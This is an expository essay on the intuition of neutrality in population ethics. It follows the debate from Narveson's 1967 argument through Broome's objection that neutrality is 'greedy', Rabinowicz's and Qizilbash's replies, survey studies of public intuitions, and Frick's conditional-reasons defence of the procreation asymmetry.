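# The intuition of neutrality: whether it is good to add happy people to the world

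## What the intuition says and how Narveson argued for it

The intuition of neutrality is the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, apart from any effects on others. It belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Philosophers have argued about the intuition since the late 1960s, partly because it affects the answers to practical questions, such as how valuable it is to save a life and how bad human extinction would be.

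A couple is deciding whether to have a child. They are sure the child would be happy, but they stay childless because they think their own lives will go a little better that way. Few people would say that they act wrongly. The philosopher John Broome gives this case in his half of Broome and Morton's symposium *The Value of a Person* (1994). He noticed that most of us think the child's happiness gave the couple no reason at all to have the child, rather than a reason that their own comfort outweighed, so even a small loss to themselves is enough to settle the matter.

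Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, thinks we react this way because we do not count the wellbeing of an added person, meaning how good her whole life is for her, as a point in favour of her existence. Crowding is a poor explanation. Every new person uses resources that others could have had, but Broome points out that people already alive use resources too, and we spend heavily on keeping them alive.

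### Narveson's argument of 1967

The debate began with a defence of utilitarianism. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), the philosopher Jan Narveson responded to the common objection that if utilitarianism is correct, we must have as many children as possible, so long as their happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson suspected that this objection rested on a fallacy and tried to identify it.

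Narveson first distinguishes two questions. One is whether we should produce a person because she would be happy, which he calls a matter of direct effects. The other is whether we should produce her because of indirect effects, such as making her parents or other people happier. He grants that a couple who somehow knew their son would bring peace to the world would have a good reason to have him. But that reason comes from the benefit to everybody else, and the objection to utilitarianism depends on a reason that comes from the son's own happiness.

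On the total view, utilitarians ought to produce the largest possible sum of happiness by whatever means. Narveson thinks that the classical utilitarians Bentham and Mill held something different, which he paraphrases as "everyone should be as happy as possible". In logical form, this means that for every person x, x should be as happy as possible, which is equivalent to "if a person exists, he should be as happy as possible". A childless couple do not breach this conditional principle, because they have no child for it to apply to. Narveson adds that for a utilitarian every duty rests on how our actions affect other people, so anyone who claims we have a duty must be able to say on whose account we have it.

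The obvious reply is that a happy child raises the general happiness. Suppose 100 people each have a happiness of 1, so the total is 100 and the average is 1. If a couple then has a child whose happiness is 2, the total rises to 102 and the average to 102/101, or about 1.01, but each of the original 100 is exactly as happy as before.

Narveson illustrates the trick with a story. The king of a country called Fervia announces that the Fervians will soon be much happier because a city on Mars, full of extremely happy Martians, is about to join the kingdom. The Fervians have no reason to be impressed. They take "Fervians" to mean themselves, but the king includes the Martians when he declares his promise fulfilled. Average happiness has risen because the group has changed. The same holds for total happiness, since its rise from 100 to 102 is no gain to any of the 100.

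The only other person who might have gained is the child, whose happiness is 2. Narveson argues that it makes no sense to ask whether the child is "happier as a result of being born". "Happier" compares two levels of happiness, and the child had no level before his birth, not even 0, because he did not exist. So nobody's happiness has increased, and Narveson concludes that there is no moral reason to bring the child into existence.

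The conclusion follows only if every moral reason has to come from a gain or loss to somebody, and a believer in the total view will not grant that. Narveson knew this, and quotes the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who compared a universe of one million happy beings with a universe of two million, all equally happy, and confessed to preferring the larger. Narveson replies that the size of a population is a matter of taste. To make it a matter of morality, he argues, would be to say that we must go out of our way to create people so as to have duties towards them, and we do not reason like that elsewhere. We have a duty to keep our promises, but nobody infers a duty to make as many promises as possible. (Johann Frick later built a defence of his own on this comparison.)

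The analogy with making promises is attractive, but I doubt it answers Smart. He prefers the larger universe because it contains more happiness, not because it offers more occasions for doing one's duty. Narveson has shown that neutrality follows if morality concerns only the gains and losses of people who exist or will exist. But he has not given anyone who starts from the view that happiness itself is good a reason to accept that condition.

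### The miserable child

Narveson holds that if we can foresee that a child would be miserable, we have a duty not to have it. He admits that this looks peculiar after what he has just argued, and he reconciles the two with a point of logic about how people comply with duties and how they break them.

The duty to relieve suffering requires us to reduce the suffering of anyone who suffers. We comply if we help those who suffer, or if there is nobody suffering to help. We break the duty only if someone exists who suffers and whom we have failed to help. Likewise, a couple who decline to have a happy child break no duty to make people happy, because there is nobody they have failed to make happy. But if the Smiths know that any child of theirs would inherit a disease that is painful throughout life, having the child would break the duty to relieve suffering, because there would then be someone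 whose misery they could have prevented.

If birth cannot make a child better off, as Narveson holds, then it cannot make him worse off either. Narveson accepts this, writing that since you cannot make someone happy by bearing him, you cannot make him miserable by bearing him. So the Smiths do not inflict suffering on their child merely by having him, whereas parents in a slum who underfeed a child and expose him to disease do inflict it, through what they do after he is born. For Narveson, the Smiths are at fault under the duty to prevent and relieve suffering.

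Narveson's argument needs a duty to "prevent" pain, not only to relieve it. A duty to relieve pain applies to the Smiths only once their child exists. To forbid having him, the duty must also cover preventing pain by not creating the person who would feel it, and on Narveson's account that makes nobody better off. If the absence of misery can matter when it benefits no one, a further argument is needed to show why the absence of happiness cannot.

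McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, made a similar objection while reviewing a later essay of Narveson's. If conceiving a child neither harms nor benefits the child, the theory can explain why we have no reason to conceive a happy child, but not why we have a reason to avoid conceiving a miserable one. McMahan suspects that Narveson was relying on a different idea, that an act is wrong only if there is or will be someone for whom it is worse. Conceiving a miserable child is worse for that child, but if we don't conceive a happy child, there is never a child for whom that is worse. This idea yields both verdicts, but it requires admitting that existence can harm a person after all.

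Narveson concludes that having children is normally a matter of moral indifference. He can think of only one case in which it might be a duty, where the existing population would suffer unless it grew. At the end of the paper he says that a universe containing people would not be morally better than one containing none, at least on utilitarian grounds. We might well prefer the universe with people, but he counts that preference as a matter of taste too.

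Six years later, in *Moral problems of population* (1973), Narveson stated the view in a sentence that is now widely quoted: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

Narveson's later view is more complicated than his slogan. In *Population and Having Children Now* (2017), half a century after his first paper, he reports that he gave up utilitarianism decades ago. He keeps what he calls his original insight, that parents confer no benefit on a child by creating it, because there is no one there to receive the benefit. But when he asks whether the fact that a child would be happy is in itself good, and so far a reason to have it, he answers "of course!" He means that the child's happiness matters to parents and to benevolent people generally, not that creating the child does it a favour, and he adds that more people are usually a benefit to those around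 them. He resists the idea that this goodness entitles anyone to force or forbid others to have children. By the same reasoning about harm and benefit, he also denies that foreseeing a bad life should stop parents from having the child, although he treats a horrible disease that soon kills the baby as a different case. Narveson thus came to think that one can accept the premise about benefit and still call happy lives good, so an argument from that premise to neutrality needs a further step.

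### Versions of neutrality

"Neutral" can mean several things. The evaluative claim is that a world with an extra happy person is neither better nor worse than an otherwise identical world without her. The normative claim concerns what we have reason to do, and holds that a child's happiness does not make it the case that you ought to have the child, or that you ought not to. Someone could accept the normative claim but reject the evaluative one, thinking that more happy people make the world better but that nobody has a reason to create them. Narveson's early arguments are mostly about duties and reasons, while his remarks on the empty universe are about which world is better.

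Broome chooses the evaluative reading. He allows that the common intuition may be fundamentally normative. If it is, his argument would not refute it, because that argument depends on what "neither better nor worse" can mean. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, finds the normative formulation more natural and defends it first.

Versions of the intuition also differ on how good an added life can be and still be neutral. Let zero mark a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. Hardly anyone is neutral about adding a life far below zero, and some people think that adding an extraordinarily good life improves the world. Broome uses "the neutral range" for the levels of wellbeing in between, at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. On the unlimited version, the range has no upper limit, so adding a life never improves the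 world, however good the life is. On a limited version, the range has an upper limit. If that limit were 80 on some scale, adding a life at 60 would be neutral and adding a life at 90 would make the world better.

Neutrality is only half of a larger view, which McMahan named "the Asymmetry" and philosophers now usually call the procreation asymmetry. On this view, the fact that a life would be worse than no life at all is a strong moral reason not to create it, but the fact that a life would be worth living is no reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create it. Frick sets out an evaluative counterpart, on which adding miserable people makes the world worse but adding happy people does not make it better. The intuition of neutrality covers only happy lives, so someone who thinks it is bad to create miserable lives does not necessarily accept it.

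The philosopher Derek Parfit raised two problems for anyone who tries to turn these views into a theory. One is the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying what is wrong with creating a worse-off person when the alternative was to create a different, better-off one. In McMahan's example, a woman has a temporary condition that would cause any child she conceived now to be handicapped. If she waits until she is well, she will have a different child, so conceiving now would not make the handicapped child worse off than he would otherwise have been. This makes it hard for a person-affecting view, on which what matters morally is how particular people fare, to explain why she should wait. Narveson responded in his 1978 essay by adding a rule that people who have decided to have a child should have the happier one if they can. McMahan objects that the rule compares one child's happiness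 with another's and so gives up the person-affecting idea it was meant to save.

The repugnant conclusion is the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The total view implies this, because a million people at a wellbeing of 1 have more wellbeing in total (1,000,000) than ten thousand people at 90 (900,000). Frick argues that rejecting the neutral half of the procreation asymmetry can lead to the same conclusion, and he counts this in the asymmetry's favour. If every added life worth living is an improvement, enough barely good lives may make up for a loss to people who were very well off.

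### How common is the intuition?

Broome describes neutrality as "our commonest intuition" and says he shares it. His evidence comes mostly from what people do in practice. When safer roads save lives, the survivors go on to have children and grandchildren, whose combined wellbeing will usually be much greater than that of the people saved. Although this is predictable, Broome knew of no economist who had counted the descendants' wellbeing when valuing road safety. This is some evidence that economists share the intuition, but they may have left descendants out for convenience.

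Psychologists have since asked people whether adding a happy person makes the world better. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) told 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral, at 0 on a scale from −100 to +100. In separate questions, participants rated how the world would change if it gained one happy person, at +100, or one unhappy person, at −100. The ratings ran from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Adding the happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding the unhappy person scored 3.08. On average, then, participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy person worsened it.

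In a follow-up, each of 369 participants saw only one of the two cases, and the starting world was either empty or held 10 billion people at level 0.

| Starting world | Happy person added | Unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

The preference for adding a happy person was stronger in the empty world, where nobody else was around to enjoy the newcomer's company. This makes it hard to explain these answers as a confusion between direct and indirect effects.

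These findings are evidence against the unlimited version of neutrality, at least as a description of what most people think. They are weaker evidence against the limited version, because a life at +100 was by stipulation the best bliss imaginable, and someone who believes in a neutral range with an upper limit could agree that such a life improves the world. Caviola and colleagues caution that the added person was far happier than the existing population's average, and that participants might have answered differently about someone nearer the average. They also asked which world was better, not what anyone had reason to do.

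Another of their experiments resembles Smart's pair of universes. Roughly half of the 789 participants compared a larger and a smaller civilisation, both with equally happy members and no shortage of resources. They rated their preference on a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 a strong preference for the larger civilisation. The mean was 5.12 for 10,000 people against 1,000, 4.33 for 10 million against one million, and 3.71 for 10 billion against one billion, which is a slight preference for the smaller civilisation. When the civilisations were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller one at every size, and generally more strongly. Neither neutrality nor the total view predicts this pattern.

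The economist Dean Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, came closer to the normative question. His participants read about a couple with two children who could not decide whether to have a third. They then said whether various facts about the possible child were an ethical reason to have it, a reason not to, or irrelevant. In two samples, of 232 and 186 people, about 74 per cent said that an especially happy life would be a reason to have the child and that an especially unhappy life would be a reason not to. Only 12.5 and 15.1 per cent, respectively, gave the answers that fit the procreation asymmetry.

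Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, thinks the design cannot support that reading. A happy child would also bring joy to its siblings. And because the couple were hesitating, the news that the child would be happy might remove a worry about illness rather than give them a reason to go ahead. Aaron also points to Spears's larger studies, in which participants judged lives rated from 0 to 10. Even for a life rated 10, at most about 47 per cent called its quality a reason in favour. However, Spears had told some participants in one of these studies that everyone else would be equally well off either way, and this made no difference to their answers.

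An earlier survey by Spears, from 2017, found a similar spread. Caviola and colleagues report that 46 per cent of its participants ranked a larger population above a smaller one when the lives were excellent, and 35 per cent did so when the lives were good. When the lives were bad, 69 per cent ranked the smaller population higher. Only 12 per cent were indifferent to size at a given level of happiness, although worries about overpopulation probably influenced the answers.

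In *Reply to Aaron* (2022), Spears answers that if isolating the asymmetry takes so much philosophical care, it is hardly an intuition people have before they meet the theory. He has a point, but Aaron is mostly asking people to separate a child's own happiness from everything that comes with it, and Narveson's argument depends on that separation. Aaron and Spears both accept that some people have the intuition and others do not. These figures suggest that only a minority of the public holds it when the added life is very happy, and nobody has yet tested it properly for lives that are ordinarily good.

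## Broome's argument against neutrality and Rabinowicz's reply

Broome argues that the evaluative version of neutrality leads to unacceptable conclusions. His argument has two stages because "neither better nor worse" can mean two things.

### Why "neutral" cannot mean "equally good"

Suppose Adam and Eve exist, and we could add a third person, Cain, at a wellbeing of 1 or 3, both inside the neutral range. If "neutral" means "equally good", the world without Cain is as good as the world with him at 1 and as good as the world with him at 3, so the two worlds with Cain must be equally good. But the world with Cain at 3 is better than the world with him at 1, because he is better off and nobody else is worse off.

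Broome's argument relies on two premises. One is transitivity: if x is as good as y, and y is as good as z, then x is as good as z. The other is the principle of personal good: if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else, then that world is better. The principle does not compare worlds with different populations, so a believer in neutrality has no special reason to reject it. Together the premises allow at most one neutral level, meaning a level of wellbeing at which adding a person leaves the world equally good.

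Nine years earlier, in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) had argued that each possible addition has exactly one such level if betterness is complete, meaning that of any two worlds, either one is better or they are equally good. He thought a single level would clash badly with intuition wherever it lay. If the level were set at a modest life, creating someone slightly above it would be worth some sacrifice by existing people. If it were set at a very good life, preventing a life that was only fairly good would be worth some sacrifice. So he gave up completeness and thought a theory with a band of neutral levels offered the best hope of progress, though he later changed his mind.

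### How neutrality becomes greedy

Without completeness, two outcomes can be incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student in wartime France, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. A defender of neutrality can say that the world with Cain and the world without him are related in the same way. This removes the contradiction. Incommensurateness is not transitive, so the world without Cain can be incommensurate with both worlds that contain him, even though one of those is better than the other.

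Broome thinks this repair creates a worse problem. Rabinowicz, who defends the repair, sets out the problem with four worlds in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009). Levels 1 and 3 are again both in the neutral range.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

B is A with Cain added at 1, so A and B are incommensurate. C is better than B, because Cain gains 2 while Eve loses only 1, and C is also more equal. If A were at least as good as C, then A would be better than B, but it is not. So A is neither better than C nor equally as good.

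C is not better than A either. A is better than D, because Eve is better off in A and Adam is no worse off. C is D with Cain added at 3, so C and D are incommensurate. If C were better than A, it would also be better than D, but it is not. So A and C are incommensurate.

Yet the move from A to C consists of a loss for Eve and the addition of Cain, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome thinks that a bad thing and a neutral thing should add up to something bad. Here the neutral addition cancels the badness of Eve's loss, and he calls such neutrality "greedy". It cancels good changes too. If Adam is at 3 and Eve at 1, then raising Eve to 2 while adding Cain at 1 does not make the world better.

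A defender of neutrality cannot escape by insisting that A is better than C after all. Since C is better than B, A would then be better than B, and adding Cain at 1 would make the world worse. Broome had met the same trouble in 1996, when he tried to state neutrality as a rule for ignoring newcomers: if one world has extra people with good lives, compare the two worlds only by how the people common to both of them fare. He applied the rule to three worlds:

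| World | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| b | 4 | 4 | 5 | does not exist |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The rule makes a better than b, and b better than c, because the third person is better off each time. But a and c contain the same people, and c has the higher total (16 against 15) and is perfectly equal, so c is better than a, and the ranking is circular. Given ordinary judgements about worlds with the same people, neutrality can't consistently let us ignore newcomers, and the version that is consistent is greedy.

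### Global warming

Broome's main reason for rejecting greedy neutrality is practical. In 2005, he expected global warming to cause hundreds of thousands of extra deaths a year through floods, drought, heat and tropical disease, and tens of millions in the long run. Warming will also change how many people ever live, because those who die young will not have the descendants they would have had, and huge migrations will affect how many children people have. Broome does not predict whether the total will rise or fall, but he expects the change to last through all later generations and to involve more people than the warming kills.

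We normally judge global warming by the harm it does and leave out its effects on population, which neutrality seemed to justify. But if neutrality is greedy, a large change in population can cancel the badness of the deaths, and it does so more easily the wider the neutral range is. Broome concludes that global warming would probably be neutral rather than bad. The same would be true of a change in taxes or social security, since these also affect how many children people have. He finds this absurd and gives up the intuition.

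Broome admits that giving up neutrality does not restore the ordinary verdict on the killing. If extra people make the world better or worse, the value they add or subtract may be larger than the harm of the killing, and we do not yet know whether it is positive or negative. He considers discounting later wellbeing so that distant descendants hardly count, but a discount rate high enough to help would make the thousands of deaths in Caesar's Gallic Wars a far greater evil than the millions in the Second World War.

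Broome accepts that the normative version of neutrality may be true, on which a couple have no responsibility to improve the world by having a child. He suggests that we might similarly be entitled to ignore global warming's effect on population when we decide what to do, even though that effect could be very good or very bad.

### A single neutral level with a vague position

Broome worked out his own theory of goodness in his book *Weighing Lives* (2004). As Rabinowicz summarises it, there is one neutral level, ν, and the value of a world is the sum, over everyone who exists in it, of that person's wellbeing minus ν:

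value = Σ (wᵢ − ν)

If the neutral level ν is 2, adding a person at level 5 increases the value of the world by 3, and adding a person at level 1 reduces it by 1. But Broome thinks ν is vague, like the boundary between red and orange. One world is definitely better than another only if it is better for every admissible precise value of ν. So on Broome's view there is a range of levels at which it is indeterminate whether adding a person makes the world better, whereas on Rabinowicz's view there is a range of levels at which adding a person definitely makes the world neither better nor worse.

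The difference matters less for global warming than one might expect. Rabinowicz imagines a disaster in which Adam falls from 30 to 3 and Eve from 40 to 3, while a hundred new people come to exist, each at 3. With ν at 1, the world without the disaster is worth 29 + 39 = 68, and the world with it is worth 102 × 2 = 204. With ν at 3, the values are 64 and 0. The ranking reverses when ν is 2.36. If Broome's vague range includes 1 and 3, he must say that it is indeterminate whether the disaster makes the world worse.

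Broome acknowledges that vagueness spreads in this way and leaves us with much the same difficulty in deciding what to do. He replies that he never called these additions neutral, so nobody should expect them to leave other values unaffected. That defence concerns the word "neutral", and the global warming case itself gives no reason to prefer a vague level to a neutral range of similar width.

### Two senses of "neutral"

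Rabinowicz accepts that his kind of neutrality is greedy, but denies that this is an objection. Broome defined a neutral addition as one that makes the world neither better nor worse. On the incommensurate reading, adding Cain meets this definition, even though the world with him is not equally as good as the world without him. The definition does not rule out that adding him affects how we should judge Eve's loss. If neutrality instead meant leaving the value of the world unchanged, a bad thing and a neutral thing should indeed add up to something bad.

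This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the surviving intuition is much less useful than the original. Economists who value road safety without counting the descendants of the people saved assume that those descendants could not affect the result. That assumption is not justified under Rabinowicz's version of neutrality, because the descendants might make the safer and the more dangerous world incommensurate.

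### Vagueness at the edge of the range

Broome also objected that a neutral range with vague limits would disappear. Suppose that Cain's wellbeing would be close to the upper limit, so that it is indeterminate whether the world with him is better than the world without him. The world without him is definitely not better, because adding him at a lower level, well inside the range, would definitely not make the world worse, and the higher level is better for him.

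Broome thought this combination impossible. According to his collapsing principle, if it is indeterminate whether x is better than y, it is also indeterminate whether y is better than x. If this principle is right, a range with vague limits has no level definitely inside it.

Rabinowicz replies with a counterexample from the philosopher Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect, except that only one has rhetorical skill. It is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill contributes to being a good philosopher, but if it does, it definitely counts in a philosopher's favour. So it is indeterminate whether the skilled speaker is the better philosopher, but the other is definitely not better. Adding Cain near the upper limit has the same structure, because the comparison depends only on whether one feature counts as an improvement.

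In a later chapter, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome concedes that the principle has exceptions and credits Luke Elson with a convincing one. For holidays, Elson prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and otherwise does not care about size. France is borderline large and Ireland is definitely not. Ireland is therefore definitely not better than France, but it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. Broome regards the example as contrived and still thinks the principle may hold in common cases.

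He now has another argument that all incommensurateness is vagueness. In his example, Sartre's student chooses to stay at home rather than travel to Britain by a fairly safe route. The next day the safe route has closed, and the student chooses a dangerous route over staying at home. He ends up with an option definitely worse than one he turned down. If staying is definitely neither better nor worse than either journey, each choice was permissible, and it is hard to say where he went wrong. If the incommensurateness is only vagueness, then however we make "better" precise, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. So the student definitely made a wrong choice, although there may be no fact about which choice was wrong.

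Someone who declined to add Cain at 3 and later chose to add him at 1 would be in the same position. Rabinowicz answers that the student's choices express circular preferences, which are impermissible. Broome objects that the student may have changed his mind overnight, and that the usual argument against circular preferences depends on the same kind of bad outcome that needed explaining.

### Parity

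Broome still objects that incommensurateness looks ad hoc here. Sartre's student faces a conflict between very different values, whereas a world with one more happy person seems to contain more of the same thing. Rabinowicz answers with a general account of value in terms of the preferences we ought to have. One thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and two things are on a par, which is one kind of incommensurateness, if we may prefer either.

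Rabinowicz applies this account in a theory he calls neutral-range utilitarianism. For any level w within the neutral range, worlds can be ranked by subtracting w from each person's wellbeing and adding up the results, and each such ranking is a permissible set of preferences. He also permits more cautious preferences, which rank one world above another only if it scores higher at every level in some part of the range. In his example, A scores (3 − w) + (4 − w) = 7 − 2w, and C scores 9 − 3w.

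| Choice of w | Score of A | Score of C | Permissible preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | C |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | indifference |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | A |

The preference between A and C reverses at w = 2. Since 1 and 3 are both in the range, it is permissible to prefer either world, so the two are on a par. On this account of value, Broome's single level implies that only one ranking is permissible, and Rabinowicz thinks it would be dogmatic to insist on that.

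In his *Reply to Rabinowicz* (2009), Broome objected that opposite preferences are permissible in matters of taste, but not when judging the moral value of the world. *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, by the economist Qizilbash, quotes this reply and suggests that public morality might require certain preferences in general but none about adding people. This makes the account coherent, but it does not explain why adding people should be an exception. Qizilbash thinks a full answer may have to appeal to the complexity of comparing worlds with different people.

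Qizilbash also describes a different view, on which parity is rough equality. An excellent French meal and an excellent Italian meal may be on a par, in that a slight improvement to one does not make it better than the other but any significant improvement does. Applied to population, this suggests that adding people with merely satisfactory lives is neutral, while adding people with flourishing lives is good and adding miserable people is bad. Broome objects that this makes the neutral range too narrow, since most people who believe in such a range think it is wide. Qizilbash replies that many different lives count as merely satisfactory, and that one could drop the condition that any significant improvement to one of two things on a par makes it better than the other. Rabinowicz's parity has no such condition, so his neutral range can be as wide as he likes. Neither view avoids greediness,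 but Qizilbash and Rabinowicz both regard it as compatible with the core of the intuition.

### The cost in bad lives

A neutral range has odd consequences when one of the options includes a bad life. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 3, and compare adding one person at −5 with adding 100 people at 1. For each level w in the range, the first addition scores −5 − w and the second scores 100 − 100w. The scores are −5 and 100 at w = 0, but −8 and −200 at w = 3. The two additions are therefore incommensurate, and it is permissible to prefer a world with one more miserable person to a world with a hundred more people whose lives are worth living.

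A theory with a precise critical level has a starker problem. If the level were 2, adding the miserable person would be better outright (−7 against −100), a result known as the sadistic conclusion. Setting the level at 0 avoids this but implies the repugnant conclusion. If Broome's vague range also runs from 0 to 3, his theory makes it indeterminate which addition is better. Rabinowicz concedes that his own verdict may seem implausible too.

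To avoid this problem, he suggests that the neutral range may cover only lives that are neither better nor worse than non-existence for the people who live them. Adding any number of bad lives would then always be worse than adding any number of good ones. But adding a person whose life is worth living would also always improve the world, so the proposal keeps a neutral range but abandons the intuition that adding happy people is neutral.

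### An argument from lotteries

Broome's objections concern worlds whose populations we know. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue against incommensurateness using cases that involve uncertainty. Suppose the neutral range runs from 1 to 3 and a coin toss decides whether Ann and Ben will exist.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann exists at 2, Ben does not exist | Ben exists at 2, Ann does not exist |
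| Lottery 2 | Ann exists at 2.1, Ben exists at 2 | neither exists |

Ann and Ben each have a 50 per cent chance of existing in either lottery. Ben's prospects are the same in both, and Ann's are slightly better in Lottery 2. Tarsney and colleagues extend the principle of personal good to cases like this. On their version, one lottery is better than another if everyone has the same chance of existing in both, and the first gives somebody better prospects and nobody worse ones. By this principle, Lottery 2 is better.

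But Lottery 1 always produces one person, and Lottery 2 produces two people or none. On the neutral-range view, every outcome of Lottery 2 is incommensurate with every outcome of Lottery 1. A principle they call Negative Dominance implies that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is at least as good as some outcome of the other. So Lottery 2 is not better, which contradicts the previous result.

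The argument needs two further premises. One is that lotteries of this kind are available for comparison. The other is that if a world is incommensurate with two others, we can slightly improve or slightly worsen somebody's life in it without ending the incommensurateness. Both are hard to deny, so a believer in the neutral range has to reject either the extended principle of personal good or Negative Dominance. (The philosopher Ralf Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, would reject the former.)

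Tarsney and colleagues think that rejecting Negative Dominance is more natural, especially for those who regard incommensurateness as vagueness. If the neutral level is 2 or lower, the world with both Ann and Ben is better than either outcome of Lottery 1. If it is higher than 2, the empty world is better than either. Broome can therefore say that Lottery 2 definitely has a better possible outcome, although it is indeterminate which one. Rabinowicz can argue similarly. Lottery 1's average score is 2 − w and Lottery 2's is 2.05 − w, so Lottery 2 scores higher whichever level w we choose. Everyone therefore ought to prefer Lottery 2, which on his account is what it means for it to be better.

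Rejecting Negative Dominance still means giving up a principle that many people find compelling. But Tarsney and colleagues acknowledge that Negative Dominance conflicts with the extended principle of personal good in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even if betterness is complete. So at least one of the two principles must have exceptions, whether or not there is a neutral range.

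## Defences from conditional reasons and from harm to particular people

Broome and Rabinowicz disagree about what neutrality commits us to, but neither explains why adding a happy life should be neutral. Frick offers an explanation in his dissertation and in a later paper, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). He argues that our reasons to give people wellbeing are conditional reasons, which apply only if those people exist.

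### Is wellbeing something to promote?

Frick traces the resistance to neutrality to a view of value he calls teleological, on which the only right response to something good is to promote it, so that as much of it exists as possible. This view implies what he calls the Transfer Thesis, the claim that if we have reason to increase some value among existing individuals, we also have reason to increase it by creating new individuals who would have it. If the thesis is true of wellbeing, making people happy and making happy people are two ways of producing the same thing.

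Frick thinks this gets the order of explanation backwards. He thinks it treats people as interchangeable containers for wellbeing, whereas wellbeing matters because people do. The objection is fair against some forms of utilitarianism, but it does not imply neutrality. As Frick acknowledges, someone could hold that we have reason to create happy people because existence benefits each of them, rather than because it adds to a total. A person with that view doesn't treat anyone as a container but still rejects the procreation asymmetry.

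He also argues that the Transfer Thesis is false of other values. We have reason to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create new people so that they could treat one another justly. Otherwise no society could be perfectly just, because it could always add more people. Frick explains Narveson's comparison with promises in the same way. A promise gives somebody a claim on us, and our reason to keep it depends on somebody having that claim. Practical needs can also have this structure, as when lacking an oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest even though owning one is no reason to climb it.

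Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, replies that the teleological picture can explain these cases. If you are going to bring a friend cookies anyway, promising them beforehand normally makes nothing better. Breaking a promise is bad, but making and keeping one has no value of its own to promote. A happy life, by contrast, is good for the person who lives it. Justice may matter only because just treatment is good for people. If so, the claim that we have no reason to create people who would live justly is an instance of the claim in dispute. A defender could answer that a happy life is good for the person who lives it without adding to the overall good, but Aaron points out that this restates the asymmetry in terms of value.

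In *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, Li finds parallels to the asymmetry outside morality. Jane knows that she will believe whatever a certain book says about the weight of clouds. If the book is wrong, she has a reason not to buy it, but if it is right, that alone seems to give her no reason to buy it. Likewise, being able to satisfy an addictive craving whenever it arose is no reason to acquire it. These cases lend the asymmetry some support, but they don't support Frick's explanation of it, because his account depends on the fact that people matter, and beliefs and desires have no rights or dignity.

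### Why a missing happy person is no loss

Frick's main argument does not depend on the parallels. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It matters that people have wellbeing only because people matter.
2. A person matters because she has moral status, which she has because of certain properties of hers. (Frick's own suggestion is that she has a good and can have reasons and choose ends.)
3. A person has properties in a world only if she exists in that world.
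4. So the fact that someone is not happy in a world is a matter of moral concern only if she exists in that world.

If a couple had a moral reason to create a happy child, their failure to do so would be a matter of moral concern. By step 4, it is not, so the couple had no such reason.

But the premises apply equally to misery. If a child who would have been miserable never exists, she has no properties in that world either, so her not suffering there should not matter morally. Yet Frick thinks we have a strong reason not to create her. Aaron considers a reply on Frick's behalf, that the miserable child exists in the world where we create her, and her life there is bad for her. He credits McMahan with the rejoinder that the happy child likewise exists in the world where we create her, and her life there is good for her.

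Frick's argument works only if ignoring a reason to create someone must leave something to regret in the world without that person. But the reason could come from what is good in the world where that person exists, and none of his premises rules this out.

### The reason against creating a miserable life

Frick still needs a reason against creating miserable lives that does not imply a reason to create happy ones. He finds it by distinguishing two kinds of conditional reason. A narrow-scope reason has the form "if we create a person, we have a reason to give her a life worth living". This gives us no reason until we create her, which is too late if she has an incurable and painful disease. A wide-scope reason has the form "we have a reason to ensure that, if we create a person, she has a life worth living". It applies before we create anyone, and we violate it only if we create someone whose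 life is not worth living.

| What we do | Is it true that, if we create a person, her life is worth living? |
|---|---|
| Create a happy person | Yes |
| Create a miserable person | No |
| Create nobody | Yes |

Philosophers commonly think that we cannot infer an unconditional reason from a wide-scope one, so Frick adds two rules of inference, following Patricia Greenspan. Suppose we have a wide-scope reason to ensure that, if we do p, we do q. If we can no longer avoid doing p, Rule 1 lets us infer a reason to do q. So once a child exists, her parents have a reason to give her a life worth living. If we cannot do q, Rule 2 lets us infer a reason not to do p. So a couple who could not give a child a life worth living have a reason not to create her. Neither rule lets us infer a reason to do p from the fact that we can do q.

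Rule 2 covers only cases where parents cannot give their child a decent life. Aaron notes that the asymmetry should arguably also hold whenever we can foresee that a child's life would be bad, including when her parents could give her a decent life but will not.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones, but argue that it explains the asymmetry only by relying on a further, unexplained asymmetry that in effect restates it. Aaron gives a concrete version of a similar problem. Suppose we also have a reason to make the conditional "if we create a person, she is not happy" false. We can do so only by creating someone happy. Anyone who accepts both this reason and Frick's has reasons to create happy people as well as reasons not to create miserable ones, and there is no logical basis for accepting only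 one of the two.

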